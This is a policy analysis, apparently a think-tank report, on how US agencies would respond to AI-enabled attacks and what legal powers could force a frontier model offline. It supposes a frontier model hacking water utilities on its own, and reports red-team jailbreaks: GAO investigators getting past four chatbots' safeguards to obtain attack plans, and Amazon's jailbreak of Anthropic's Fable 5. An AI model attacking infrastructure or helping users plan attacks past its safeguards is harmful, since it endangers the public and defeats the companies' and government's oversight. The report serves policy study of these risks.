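The Oil and Chemical Incident Annex relies heavily on the national oil and chemical spill plan, which officials struggled to reconcile with the general framework after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The EPA normally leads the response inland, and the Coast Guard leads it on the coast. If the release was deliberate, the FBI again investigates.

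In a radiation emergency, the lead agency usually depends on who owned or licensed the material. The Energy Department leads for its own sites, the Defense Department for its weapons and bases, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the power plants it licenses. After a terrorist attack, the FBI would run the investigation while FEMA coordinated relief. They would still need the Energy Department, whose scientists can identify the material and map the fallout. AI probably adds less to the nuclear danger than to the biological or chemical ones, because nuclear material is harder to get than advice on using it.

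### What is still in force

The biological annex dates from May 2023 and replaced versions from 2008 and 2017. FEMA left a gap in it for toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and later filled it with the *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025). FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) came out in the same month as the biological annex. The chemical annex appears to date from 2021. No replacement for any of them appears to be public, so they are probably all still current.

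The biological annex dates from May 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old. It acknowledges that advances in technology can make biological weapons easier to obtain, but its table of contents lists nothing on AI.

The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office no longer exists. It used to buy radiation detectors, run air sensors for pathogens in large cities, and train local responders. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) traces the closure to the department's spending law for 2026, which the House passed on 30 April. The law moved the office's staff, money and duties to other parts of the department. FEMA got the training group, and Customs and Border Protection got the radiation detectors. Legis1, which tracks legislation, calls the closure the one major concession the administration won in that law. A House bill from February to extend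 the office's authorisation was still in committee at last report, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7512 (119th)* (2026).

Coyle thinks some of these moves make sense, and he is probably right. Border officers use the radiation detectors, and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. He worries more about lost influence, because a civil servant with the title of coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary. The nuclear annex still lists the closed office as supporting a response, so anyone following it during an emergency would need to find out who now does each of the office's jobs.

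Congress created the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022 to coordinate the government's work on biological threats. The office still exists in law, but by mid-2025 it had almost no staff, and Gerald Parker, the official expected to oversee it, resigned that July. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of the Biden administration. Cuts early in Trump's second term removed much of that expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild it, partly because officials feared that AI would make deadly pathogens easier to create.

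The Department of Homeland Security is also rebuilding its biosurveillance capabilities. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that the department's science directorate wants more test sites, partnerships with industry and new internal roles to lead the work. Better detection would help against any outbreak, but health officials would still need to know whom to call at an AI company.

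### An outbreak and a chatbot

Suppose hospitals in two cities report the same unusual infection within a week. State laboratories identify the pathogen, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirms the result. Nobody can explain how the infection reached both cities at once, so the FBI joins the investigation.

The biological annex fits the first few days very well, because doctors can treat the infection without knowing who designed the pathogen. The annex also prepares officials for several likely problems. For example, the first known patients may live far from the place of release, and a new drug could take months or years to develop.

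On day five the FBI arrests a man and searches his laptop. He had spent three months asking a commercial chatbot for help.

The FBI can probably get his conversations without any special plan. It can send the developer a letter requiring it to preserve the account's records, then get a warrant for the contents. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company may also hand over messages at once if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Developers generally treat chatbot conversations as covered by these rules. The FBI should send the preservation letter quickly, because a developer may erase a chat about a month after the user deletes it.

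Police already read suspects' chatbot conversations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, recounts that after a Tesla Cybertruck exploded in Las Vegas in January 2025, investigators found that the man responsible had consulted ChatGPT. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months using a chatbot before stabbing three classmates that May. These cases suggest that ordinary criminal law is adequate for reading one suspect's conversations. They are less useful for understanding what comes next, because in Las Vegas the attacker was dead and there were no sick victims waiting to learn what had made them ill.

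In the outbreak, the chatbot records are useful to doctors as well as investigators. They may show whether the suspect tried to alter the pathogen, which would help the CDC decide which treatments to test first. The FBI will want to keep the conversations confidential for a trial, but the annex requires the two sides to work closely together, so an agent would probably pass on the important parts. It would still help to have someone present who could judge whether the chatbot's advice was any good, since a chatbot can be wrong and the suspect may not have followed its advice.

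Horizon identifies two places where the government could find someone to interpret chatbot records. CAISI has a mandate to evaluate what models can do in biology, and three of the Energy Department's laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have deep expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The biological annex does not clearly give that role to either.

Then somebody asks how many other people got the same help.

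Only the developer can answer that quickly, by searching its conversations for similar requests. The search will find many students, novelists, vaccine researchers and curious members of the public, and possibly one or two people whose messages are alarming. The FBI could get a warrant for a named suspect's account fairly easily, but a warrant for everyone who had asked about a subject would be much harder to defend in court. The developer could run the search voluntarily and report the most alarming users under the emergency rule, but it would have to decide for itself whether that meant five names or 5,000. It may miss an accomplice if it reports too few, and the FBI will waste days interviewing harmless users if it reports too many.

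The developer also has to fix the weakness that let the suspect get past the model's safeguards. It can close his account in a minute and might be able to block similar requests within a day. But other companies' models may have the same weakness, and somebody ought to warn those companies privately before the method becomes public. CAISI would be a sensible choice because it has agreements with the leading developers. The FBI might object that the method is evidence. As in the hospital example, no plan specifies who would weigh those concerns or decide whether to withdraw the model altogether.

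| Task | Who would do it | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients and trace the outbreak | States, with the health department leading the federal side | Biological Incident Annex |
| Find the attacker | FBI | Biological Incident Annex, in its plan for intentional incidents |
| Clean up contaminated sites | EPA | National Response Framework |
| Warn the public about further attacks | Secretary of Homeland Security and Attorney General | Biological Incident Annex |
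| Get the suspect's conversations | FBI | Stored Communications Act |
| Find other users who got similar help | The developer, if it chooses to | No plan appears to assign this |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | The developer, if it chooses to | No plan appears to assign this |
| Warn other AI companies about the weakness | Possibly CAISI | No plan appears to assign this |
| Prepare for repeated attacks | FBI and the health department | Biological Incident Annex, in part |

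### Whether this calls for a new plan

There is a good case that the government doesn't need a separate plan for AI-enabled attacks. Agencies are already responsible for most of the work in the table, including nearly all the work that saves lives in the first week. Attackers have always had sources of help, such as textbooks, colleagues and websites, and the government does not write a separate disaster plan for each one. A plan for AI-enabled outbreaks might do harm if officials spent the first day arguing about whether AI was involved, since nobody would know until the FBI found the attacker's laptop.

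Repeated attacks also have a precedent. Whoever mailed the anthrax letters in 2001 sent a second batch three weeks after the first. The biological annex's plan for intentional incidents already has pre-attack phases for an elevated threat and a credible threat. Officials could return to those phases after an arrest if they thought somebody else was preparing to strike.

The FBI usually judges whether there will be another attack by looking at the suspect's contacts. Agents can interview a colleague who taught the suspect what he needed, but if he learned it from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the next attacker may never have met him. The best evidence of that next attacker is on the developer's servers, so a response that leaves the developer out until prosecutors need it could easily miss signs of another attack.

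So the plans mostly apply, and as in the hospital example, a short supplement would probably cover what they lack. It would name somebody to contact the developer, define which users the developer should report, and assign CAISI or a national laboratory to read the conversations. None of this would work if the attacker had run an open-weight or stolen model on his own computer, because the developer would have no records to search.

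Al Mauroni, who has followed US defences against biological attack for two decades, is much less satisfied with the existing plans and doesn't consider the overall programme particularly deep or sophisticated. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Mauroni (2026) complains that discussions of "biodefense" often deal only with the response and neglect prevention, protection and recovery. That criticism also applies to the example, where the most useful time to act on the chatbot was three months before day five, when the developer might have noticed the conversations.

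### What GAO tested

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave Congress some direct evidence on how well developers prevent this sort of help. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to investigate malicious uses of commercial AI. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of the four most popular platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties or an electrical grid attack meant to cause economic harm.

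All four platforms produced a plan in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time with common techniques. They then checked the plans by visiting sites and consulting experts, including a fire department's bomb squad commander. GAO concluded that the information was good enough to plan and carry out an attack. But one plan put roads in the wrong places, and investigators found high walls blocking the view of some targets, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

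GAO acknowledged that none of the information was new. But the platforms assembled it within hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months. That could matter a great deal to an impatient or unskilled attacker.

GAO ran the test only once on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), and seems to have had no comparison group working with only a search engine. GAO also withheld which platform produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. The test didn't cover biological, chemical or nuclear attacks. Developers tend to guard those subjects more closely than others, so the same techniques might work less well there.

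All four companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Anthropic accepted that a determined person can get harmful material out of an AI system by lying about the purpose of a request, but said that it could not verify GAO's findings. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI said it was working on safety with each release. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. That is fair, but it applies to any test that takes months to publish, and the newer models are also more capable.

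GAO's report has no recommendations section. It ends by describing AI misuse as a growing risk to national and economic security, and leaves Congress to decide what to do. Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

The evidence on biology comes mainly from experts whom AI companies pay to test their models. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, was so shaken by a chatbot's answers that he went for a walk to clear his head. The company later added safeguards that Relman considered insufficient, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). As an expert, Relman could recognise a dangerous answer, but his alarm doesn't show whether a beginner could have used it.

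The main dispute is whether AI can help amateurs make biological weapons. Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain at the bench and can't easily learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) reply in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on this idea. They point to a Norwegian extremist who taught himself some difficult chemistry and built a working bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can succeed without a teacher, but he worked with chemicals, and living organisms may be harder to handle. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects AI's biological abilities to jump suddenly, as its hacking abilities did with Mythos, though Horizon notes that many people doubt this.

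Developers sometimes catch dangerous users themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles, according to ABC News. No federal law appears to require developers to report such users to the FBI.

### What Congress and the White House have tried

In July 2023 Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act. It would have required the health department to write a strategy for dealing with misuse of AI that threatened the nation's health. They proposed it alongside a bill that would have required the department to assess the biological risks of AI. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, without a vote in the full Senate.

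The strategy would have been an obvious place to specify who contacts the developer, but the bill didn't require that. A department can also meet a requirement to write a strategy with a document that few people ever use. The bill would at least have made the health department think about chatbots before an outbreak.

Representative August Pfluger introduced a later bill, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, in February 2025. It got further than the earlier one, passing the House in November 2025, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to report on terrorists' use of AI every year for five years. Congress.wiki's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025) lists attempts to enhance chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the subjects the reports would cover. The reports would help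 officials judge how serious the threat is, but would not assign anyone a role in a response.

Pfluger also asked GAO for a review more relevant to the gap, on how agencies work with technology companies to detect and disrupt terrorists who use AI, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). That request is separate from Hassan's, and GAO does not appear to have published an answer yet.

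The White House has concentrated on making pathogens harder to obtain. In May 2025 Trump gave his science office 90 days to revise the rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, a deadline it appears to have missed. The AI Action Plan that July recommended that institutions with federal research money buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and that suppliers share information about suspicious buyers. Screening could stop an attacker regardless of which chatbot he had used, even one running on his own computer. It might also give the FBI a second list of names to compare with the AI developer's, if someone were assigned to compare them.

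## Which existing emergency powers could the government use?

No existing emergency power clearly lets the federal government order a US company to immediately stop running a model in its own data centre. If somebody is using the model to commit a crime, a judge could probably authorise the FBI to seize or disconnect the servers. If the threat comes from abroad, the president could try using the law behind economic sanctions. The Defense Production Act might work in other cases, but nobody has used it this way, and it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

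Suppose that at 8 p.m., officials conclude that a frontier model is breaking into the control systems of several water utilities, and they want it taken offline by midnight. The model runs in its developer's own data centre in the United States. The developer thinks its model isn't responsible and refuses to take it offline.

Most developers would probably agree to stop, as OpenAI did in July. The power to compel a company matters when it disputes the facts, or when stopping would break its contracts with customers. In the second case, the company might even welcome an order.

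### Sanctions law

Most US sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president first declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which takes only a signature. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can pass a resolution to end it sooner, but the president can veto the resolution. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, counts IEEPA as the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the 1976 act.

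The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, but only in response to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least in substantial part from outside the country. If foreign hackers were behind the attacks on the water utilities, the president could forbid the developer to serve them. He might not need a new declaration, because President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and later presidents renewed it. But that order would cut off only the hackers. To stop the model altogether, the government would have to argue that foreigners have an interest in the model, perhaps through their investments or contracts. If the model were attacking the utilities on its own, the president couldn't easily point to a foreign threat.

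IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use the act against TikTok, largely because of these exemptions. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear whether model weights count as information. A chatbot's answers would probably qualify for the exemption more easily than commands that open a valve at a water plant.

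In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. The Court reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not necessarily include a power to tax them, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. The act's text supports a shutdown order better than a tariff, because it lets the president prohibit some transactions. But government lawyers can no longer count on the Court to read the act's broad terms generously.

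In *The White House Chapter* (2024), the Center for American Progress was fairly hopeful about using IEEPA and the Defense Production Act to address AI risks. Ball and Frazier thought in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that courts would likely reject IEEPA as a basis for making US companies submit their models for review. They were discussing routine testing, and the case for using IEEPA would be much stronger during a foreign attack. For a purely domestic malfunction, though, their scepticism seems right.

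### Export controls

The government can impose export controls without declaring an emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for particular exports. It sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

The letter would be fast enough, but running a model in an American data centre isn't an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the bureau might try to control:

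- The weights fit the law best, but they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would mostly lock out foreign employees. Some of those employees may be the engineers who could fix the problem.
- Dangerous outputs, such as attack code, arguably count as controlled technology when they reach a foreigner.
- Remote use of a model is the doubtful one, because export law has not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to change that.

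A letter could still, in practice, force a developer to shut down a public model if the developer could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones, as happened to Anthropic in June. It would have much less effect on a model with no outside customers, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to supply the Korean War. A stopgap spending law moved the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Senators were still negotiating the next spending package on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The DPA has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies can't issue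 new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

While the act is in force, the president can easily meet the condition for using it, which is to act in the interest of "national defense". The statutory definition of that term, reproduced by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. Federal guidance quoted by the Institute for Law & AI lists dealing with cyberattacks among the act's proper uses.

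Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. An executive order divides these powers among six agencies, and Commerce would most likely handle computing.

Title I does not mention stopping a dangerous activity, but a creative reading could come close to allowing it. Commerce could place a top-priority order for all the data centre's computing power, leaving none for the model, and use it to look for flaws in the utilities' software. But the regulations give a company at least six hours to accept or reject an emergency order, so it could answer an order sent at 8 p.m. after the midnight deadline. Commerce can also issue directives that tell a company to refrain from certain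 actions. These are the closest thing to a stop order in the system, though a court would still ask whether Congress meant Title I to cover this use.

The Institute for Law & AI discusses a similar idea, having officials order companies that don't meet safety requirements to put other work ahead of dangerous models. It says this would be more aggressive than any past use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. The government hasn't used the allocation power since the Cold War. It used the priorities power during COVID-19 to get masks and ventilators made faster, and in October 2026 the Trump administration turned to the act to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. Lawfare, a legal publication, says the act's core powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories and are an awkward fit for disputes about AI safeguards.

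The government couldn't use the act to take over the data centre either. The original version let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

The DPA would be more useful if the developer were willing to cooperate. Section 707 protects companies from liability, including lawsuits by customers, when they break a contract to comply with an order. Section 705 lets officials demand information, so they could ask for the model's logs that evening. Section 708 lets competitors make government-approved agreements without breaking antitrust law, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests that AI companies could use it to agree on a pause. Sections 707 and 708 would remain in force if the act lapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). President Biden used the act to make AI companies report their safety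 tests, but Trump scrapped that requirement and had not invoked the act on AI by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (section 606 in the US Code) comes closest to an off switch. Once the president proclaims a national emergency, even without a foreign threat, he can close or take control of radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation.

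The difficulty is that the definition of a device requires it to be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, because Congress was trying in 1951 to stop enemy bombers from steering by American radio signals. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the servers that run AI, but it doubts that courts would agree and calls such a use unprecedented.

Another part of the section lets the president close facilities for wire communication, which sounds much more like a data centre's internet connection. Cutting that connection wouldn't stop the model running, but it would stop the attacks on the water utilities. However, the president would first have to proclaim a war or the threat of one, which he could perhaps do if a hostile state were behind the attacks.

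### Federal networks and the power grid

CISA can issue emergency directives within hours when it knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat to federal systems. In December 2020, after hackers compromised software made by SolarWinds, it told agencies on a Sunday night to disconnect the affected products and report back by noon on Monday. These directives bind only civilian federal agencies, so CISA could order an agency to stop using the model but could not order the developer to do anything.

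Ball and Frazier point to another CISA power, which applies when a significant cyber incident has happened or is imminent. It opens a fund that can pay for threat hunting, malware analysis and help with repairs, including for private companies. The fund would help the water utilities but wouldn't affect the model.

The Energy Department has two emergency powers over electricity. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power during a shortage or other emergency. The department has mostly used it to keep power plants running. Under section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, the president can declare a grid security emergency. The Secretary can then order measures to protect the grid, without a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. These orders can bind users of critical grid equipment as well as its owners.

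If the model were attacking power stations, cutting electricity to its data centre might count as protecting the grid. That argument is weak if the model is attacking water utilities. The data centre would probably also have diesel generators that could keep it running past midnight.

### Warrants and seizures

The FBI has more practice with court orders than with any of these statutes. In 2011 the Justice Department persuaded a judge to let it send a stop command to computers infected with Coreflood, a program that stole banking details. In 2021 the FBI got a warrant to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers without telling the owners first. In January 2024 it announced a similar operation on hundreds of home and office routers that Chinese hackers had hijacked.

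A prosecutor can get a warrant by phone in a few hours. The judge needs probable cause to believe that the servers contain evidence of a crime or that somebody used them to commit one. The owner doesn't have to be a suspect. If a customer was directing the attacks, the FBI could probably seize the servers involved, or get permission to disconnect them.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be harder to use if nobody had directed the model, because it punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and a model is not a person. Prosecutors might argue that the developer became responsible by keeping the model running after officials warned it at eight o'clock, but they would be testing a new legal theory with little time. The police can also enter a building without a warrant to prevent imminent death or serious injury. That might justify disconnecting the model if the water were about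 to become poisonous, but not keeping it off for a month.

The botnet cases were also easier because the owners of the infected machines were victims who lost nothing they wanted to keep. The developer would lose its main product and would quickly challenge the government in court.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What it can compel | Speed | Would it stop the model tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
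| IEEPA, with the National Emergencies Act | Declared emergency over a foreign threat | President, then usually the Treasury | An end to dealings that involve foreigners | Hours | Only with a foreign link, and probably only for some users |
| Export controls | Risk to national security or foreign policy | Bureau of Industry and Security | An end to unlicensed exports | Hours | Not directly, though a public model might go offline |
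| Defense Production Act, Title I | Need to promote national defence | President; Commerce for computing | Priority for government work | At least six hours for an emergency order | Possibly, on an untested reading |
| Communications Act, section 706 | National emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wires | President | Closure of stations, devices or connections | Hours | Doubtful, unless war threatens |
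| CISA emergency directive | Substantial threat to federal systems | CISA | Action by civilian agencies | Hours | No |
| Grid emergency orders | Power shortage, or an attack on the grid | Energy Secretary, after the president in the second case | Steps to supply or protect electricity | Hours | Only if the model threatens the grid |
| Warrant or seizure | Probable cause of a crime | Judge, at the Justice Department's request | Search, seizure or disconnection | Hours | Probably, if a person is using it for crime |

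The Institute for Law & AI also looked at tools that are too slow for an overnight response, such as Federal Trade Commission settlements that made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. The institute concluded that existing law could not support a full licensing system for frontier AI. A court might be more sympathetic to stopping one model for a few days, which is a smaller request.

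### Constitutional objections

A president might order the shutdown and claim constitutional power to protect the country. President Truman made a similar claim in April 1952, when he seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Courts now mostly follow Justice Jackson's opinion in that case, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when Congress has rejected it.

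The developer could argue that Congress rejected seizures when it let the DPA's requisition power expire. The government could reply that Congress has never considered a model attacking water plants, and that presidents have always had the authority to repel sudden attacks. That reply is fairly strong on the first night of the emergency, but it weakens with each day that Congress is able to act and doesn't.

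The free speech objection has some precedent. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because the rules restricted speech before it happened. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government has a stronger case for restricting weights than source code, since weights tell a computer what to do and people can't read them. A shutdown also does not stop anyone from publishing. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution, which had nothing to do with the books. Officials could rely on that case if they shut down a model because it was hacking utilities, but they should lose if they shut it down because of its political answers.

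The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. This affects how much the government owes more than whether it can act, and it may owe nothing. During the Second World War, the government ordered most gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The owners sued for compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958 in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining*. A data centre that officials closed but did not occupy would be in a similar position to those mines. Taking over the computers for government work would be much more likely to require payment.

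### The danger of abuse

A February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how officials might misuse these powers. Anthropic's contract prohibited the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the restrictions removed, and officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to use the software without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that Congress did not intend the act to give officials "tools to extort American companies", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The administration apparently dropped that threat and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, according to Lawfare.

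That dispute was about a contract and involved no emergency. Officials who can shut down a company's main product could use the threat to win other disputes, and the developer would have little time to object. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that administrations of both parties have stretched that act into a general tool for helping favoured industries. A vague shutdown power would probably also be used beyond its original purpose.

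The usual reply is that Congress can limit a power by requiring written reasons, a short expiry date and quick review by a judge. A warrant already has most of these protections, which is a good reason to prefer one when there is evidence of a crime. Another is that officials without a clear power may still stretch an old statute or pressure the company in private, and both are harder for a court to check. Axios observed in July that AI companies needed to keep the government happy even though the rules were officially voluntary. The Pentagon's threat supports this reply as much as it supports Warren's argument, since Hegseth did not need a new law to make the threat.

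### Why a power may fail anyway

A valid emergency power may be useless within hours if nobody knows who should use it. At first, the Justice Department would be looking for evidence of a crime and the Treasury for a foreign link. Commerce might be ready to use the Defense Production Act, but unless an existing finding covered the work, it would need a written finding from Defense, Energy or Homeland Security that the work promotes national defence.

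Somebody would then have to deliver the order to a person at the company who could carry it out. That person would need to know which of perhaps thousands of servers were running the model, and whether the company was also running it in a rented data centre. Officials would need a way to check that the model had stopped.

Presidents can be slow to use even a familiar statute. Trump signed an order invoking the Defense Production Act for COVID-19 on 18 March 2020, but he waited until 27 March before using it to make General Motors build ventilators. Reluctance to command private companies probably explains more of that delay than paperwork does. In the test case, a nine-day delay would be far too long.

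*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended agreeing in advance on the triggers for a response, dividing responsibilities clearly among agencies and holding regular drills. For a shutdown, officials could draft the orders now, choose who signs each one, and practise serving them on a developer that had agreed to take part. The drafting alone would be worthwhile, because government lawyers would find out which of these powers they were willing to defend in court.

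## What did the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models show?

The government got two frontier models switched off about a day after a company complained to it about one of them, using a tool made for another purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. There was no published rule on who should make such a decision or what evidence they needed.

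The order is the first known case of the US government forcing a frontier model offline, so it is the best available evidence of how officials would do so in an emergency. The situation was not quite a frontier AI emergency, because nobody had stolen the models or caused large-scale harm with them, though officials feared that somebody soon would.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and passed requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model.

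The public release was therefore only as safe as Fable's safeguards. Uren (2026) points out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request, would have given every Fable user Mythos's abilities.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak within days, though not a universal one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

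Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that there was a "national security threat". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

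The two sides disagree about whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while Uren cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic had declined. Both accounts could be true if one office approved the release and another objected.

### How serious the threat was

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release without safeguards, and a trusted partner was now reporting a way around them. Officials could reverse a shutdown later, but not an attack on a bank. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused.

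Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it repeated the work with other models, and that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

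Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but some outside experts who saw the research agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, thought some of the findings were valid but that none justified such a strong reaction.

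The government may have had evidence that it hasn't published. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that CAISI handles such assessments. No CAISI assessment from before the order appears to be public. CAISI later tested Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding makes an emergency shutdown harder to defend, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

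The administration may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign telecoms company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic had cut the company off. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

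A ban on foreign users makes much more sense as a response to Chinese access than to a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily. But Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. If Chinese access was the real concern, Anthropic spent the first days trying to fix the jailbreak instead.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

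Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the same kind of letter Commerce had earlier used to restrict Nvidia's chip sales. Commerce usually sends these letters to control sales to particular foreign buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but this one covered every foreign national.

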